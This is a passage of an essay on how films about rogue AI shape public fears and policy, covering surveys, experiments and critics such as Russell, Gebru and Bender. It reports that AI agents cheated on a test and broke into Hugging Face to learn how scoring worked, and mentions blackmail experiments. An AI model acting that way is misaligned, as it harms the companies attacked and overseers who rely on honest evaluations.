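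The film gave Selva a name for the problem, but there is no good evidence that it influenced his answer. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already required human judgement over the use of force. IBTimes UK's *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general* describes a later hearing at which a senator asked him about the directive's approaching expiry. Selva replied that it wasn't reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life, which is a view people can hold without the film's influence. The name also leaves out a likelier problem, in which a tired analyst approves a long list of targets suggested by software.

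There is even weaker evidence that a story influenced President Joe Biden, who signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Biden had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press (AP) that "if he hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. The AP report, which Fortune (2023) carried, also describes scientists briefing Biden on what AI could do for physics and weather forecasting.

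Two days later, Fortune wrote that the film "helped inspire" the order. Reed's remark is a weaker claim, because it implies Biden was already concerned. His administration had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, nine months before the film came out. The film may have made the danger more vivid to him, but there is no sign that it changed what the order required.

### "Skynet Day"

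In July 2026, some people began calling the 22nd "Skynet Day" after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. ABC News' *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026), an AP story, doesn't say who came up with the name, and HotNews.ro's *A venit „Ziua Skynet” și noi n-am băgat de seamă?* says only that it arose online. The date marks the public's alarm, since the attack had ended nine days earlier.

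The label shows that *The Terminator* affects how people talk about AI, but not that the film affected any official decision. After OpenAI's disclosure, Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety testing and for companies to report security incidents, but the break-in alone was reason enough to call for both.

Press comparisons with fiction became more serious after the agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July 2026. On 5 July, *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (Greenbaum, 2026) compared the blackmail experiments with HAL 9000's behaviour, but its summary included the assurance that "nothing of the sort can happen yet".

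The AP's Skynet Day story stresses the likeness between Skynet and real AI. It opens by saying that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, warned everyone, and argues that Skynet now looks more like a forecast than pure speculation. But it adds that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand".

Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent at NPR, emphasised the difference. On *Cineplexity* in September 2026, he said he didn't know that the world was heading for "The Terminator" scenario just yet. He preferred a comparison with *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and then leaves him locked in a building to die. Viewers realise at the end that they never knew what the robot was thinking. Brumfiel found the agents' messages similarly strange, because the agents had a task but nobody had told them to attack a company to carry it out.

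*Ex Machina* is the better comparison, because people worried that the agents were unpredictable, not that they hated humanity. It is also imperfect, because METR worked out much of what the agents were trying to do from their written reasoning, whereas the robot in the film hides her plans until the end.

Some early coverage used comparisons from outside science fiction. Henrys, in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'*, quotes the security executive Katie Moussouris, who compared the models to octopuses and to the escape artist Harry Houdini. Both comparisons convey skill at escaping without falsely implying that the agents wanted to destroy humanity. A few articles can't show how the press as a whole changed. That would require counting such comparisons in a large sample of coverage from before and after July.

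### What audiences believe

Most people in rich countries have probably seen a film about dangerous AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. That figure combines three sources, so the share who learn about AI from films could be much smaller.

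In 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and researchers from the University of Cambridge published a report on stories about AI. The report concluded that those in the English-speaking West tend towards utopian or dystopian extremes, and warned that inaccurate stories could affect research and regulation. It drew on workshops and earlier research, and did not measure how much any story changed people's views.

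Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain for "Scary Robots" (2019). They described eight common ideas about AI, based on four hopes and four fears that Cave and Dihal had identified, and asked how people felt about each. Six of the eight caused more concern than excitement. The exceptions were AI that makes life easier and AI that extends life. When asked what AI was, a quarter of respondents described robots. This fits the idea that films shape what people imagine, but people also see real robots in factories and on the news. The survey measured reactions to short descriptions, so it can't show where the concern came from.

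Kelley and colleagues ran a larger survey in July 2019, with 10,005 people in eight countries. They did not define AI and asked respondents to describe their feelings about it in their own words. The answers fell into four main groups: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. Respondents expected AI to help in healthcare and worried about privacy and jobs. The most common view was that AI's overall effect could be good or bad, depending on what happens. The participants came from online panels, which represent the general population poorly in Brazil, India and Nigeria.

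In a 2018 Gallup survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, 76 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives, although most had presumably seen at least one uprising film. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that such films have made people hostile to AI in general. The films could still affect narrower opinions, such as whether an army should use autonomous weapons.

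In "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more strongly opposed to autonomous weapons. But the viewers had chosen the films themselves, so the films may not have caused their opposition.

An invented example shows how large a misleading gap could be. Suppose that half of 1,000 people are anxious about technology. Of the anxious people, 70 per cent watch uprising films and 80 per cent oppose autonomous weapons. For everyone else, the figures are 30 and 40 per cent. If the films have no effect at all, the results are:

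- viewers: (350 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.4) / 500 = 68 per cent opposed
- non-viewers: (150 × 0.8 + 350 × 0.4) / 500 = 52 per cent opposed

The 16-point gap comes entirely from who chose to watch.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing who reads the story. Martina Mara and Markus Appel ran a 2015 field experiment in which 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Some read a science fiction story beforehand, some read an information leaflet and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. This is evidence that fiction can change how people react to a robot. It is weak evidence about the effects of uprising films, because the story was meant to give the robot a meaningful background, and the experiment measured an immediate feeling rather than a lasting opinion.

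Properly testing an uprising film's effect on opinion would take many more people. If a film raised opposition to autonomous weapons from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, with half of them watching something else. They would also have to survey the participants again months later, because even the strong effect of talking to a persuasive AI had mostly faded after that long.

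Recent polls suggest that people's main fears about AI are closer to everyday life than to Skynet. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 77 per cent worried that people could use AI to cause political chaos, and 71 per cent that it would put too many people out of work permanently. In the same poll, 48 per cent said the government should never use AI to choose the target of a military strike. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 57 per cent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high. Their most common reason, given by 27 per cent of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships. Both polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, so fear of losing control of AI may have grown since.

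### Whether the stories help or mislead

Some researchers think that talk of all-powerful AI distracts from harm that is already happening. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They objected to the letter's focus on hypothetical dangers and wanted regulators to deal with exploited workers, the use of people's data without consent, fake media and the concentration of power in a few companies.

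Stuart Russell has almost the opposite complaint. He takes the danger of losing control of AI very seriously, and thinks pictures of killer robots make real warnings easier to dismiss. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, he criticised newspapers for illustrating articles about autonomous weapons with the Terminator. Readers then assume such weapons are science fiction, he said, although people can already buy them. Better pictures alone would probably not satisfy Gebru and Bender, because they object to the priority the warnings receive.

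David Kirby, who studies how scientists work with film-makers, thinks that frightening films can be useful. In MEL Magazine, he described "The WarGames Effect", in which scientists advise on a film to make the public take a risk seriously. The advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* (both 1998) wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid impacts, and Kirby says the films led to public hearings. He compares such films to the Ghost of Christmas Future in *A Christmas Carol*, because they show people a terrible future that they can still prevent.

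According to WTOP, Cameron made a similar claim for his own work: "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." But *The Terminator* is much less useful as a warning than *WarGames* was. Ware had told the writers of *WarGames* that military staff sometimes left computers open to outside connections so they could work from home. Vessey's staff could check whether that sort of intrusion was possible, and they answered within a week. If a president asked whether a defence network could suddenly become self-aware, nobody would know what to check. Officials would have a much better question to investigate if they saw a film in which agents cheated on a test and broke into a company to find out how the scoring worked.

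Other critics think AI companies benefit from the image of a godlike machine. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise superhuman AI and people who warn about it both make the technology seem more powerful than it is, which helps companies attract customers and investment. OpenAI's first statement about the Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support. It admitted to "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which also sounds like an advertisement. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Henrys that his company's agents already got similar results without the latest models.

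However, a frightening claim can benefit a company and still be true. METR's investigation confirmed that the attack was serious, and OpenAI later paused training and withheld a model it had planned to sell. A company known for powerful AI may attract investors, but it also attracts regulators if it becomes known for losing control of that AI.
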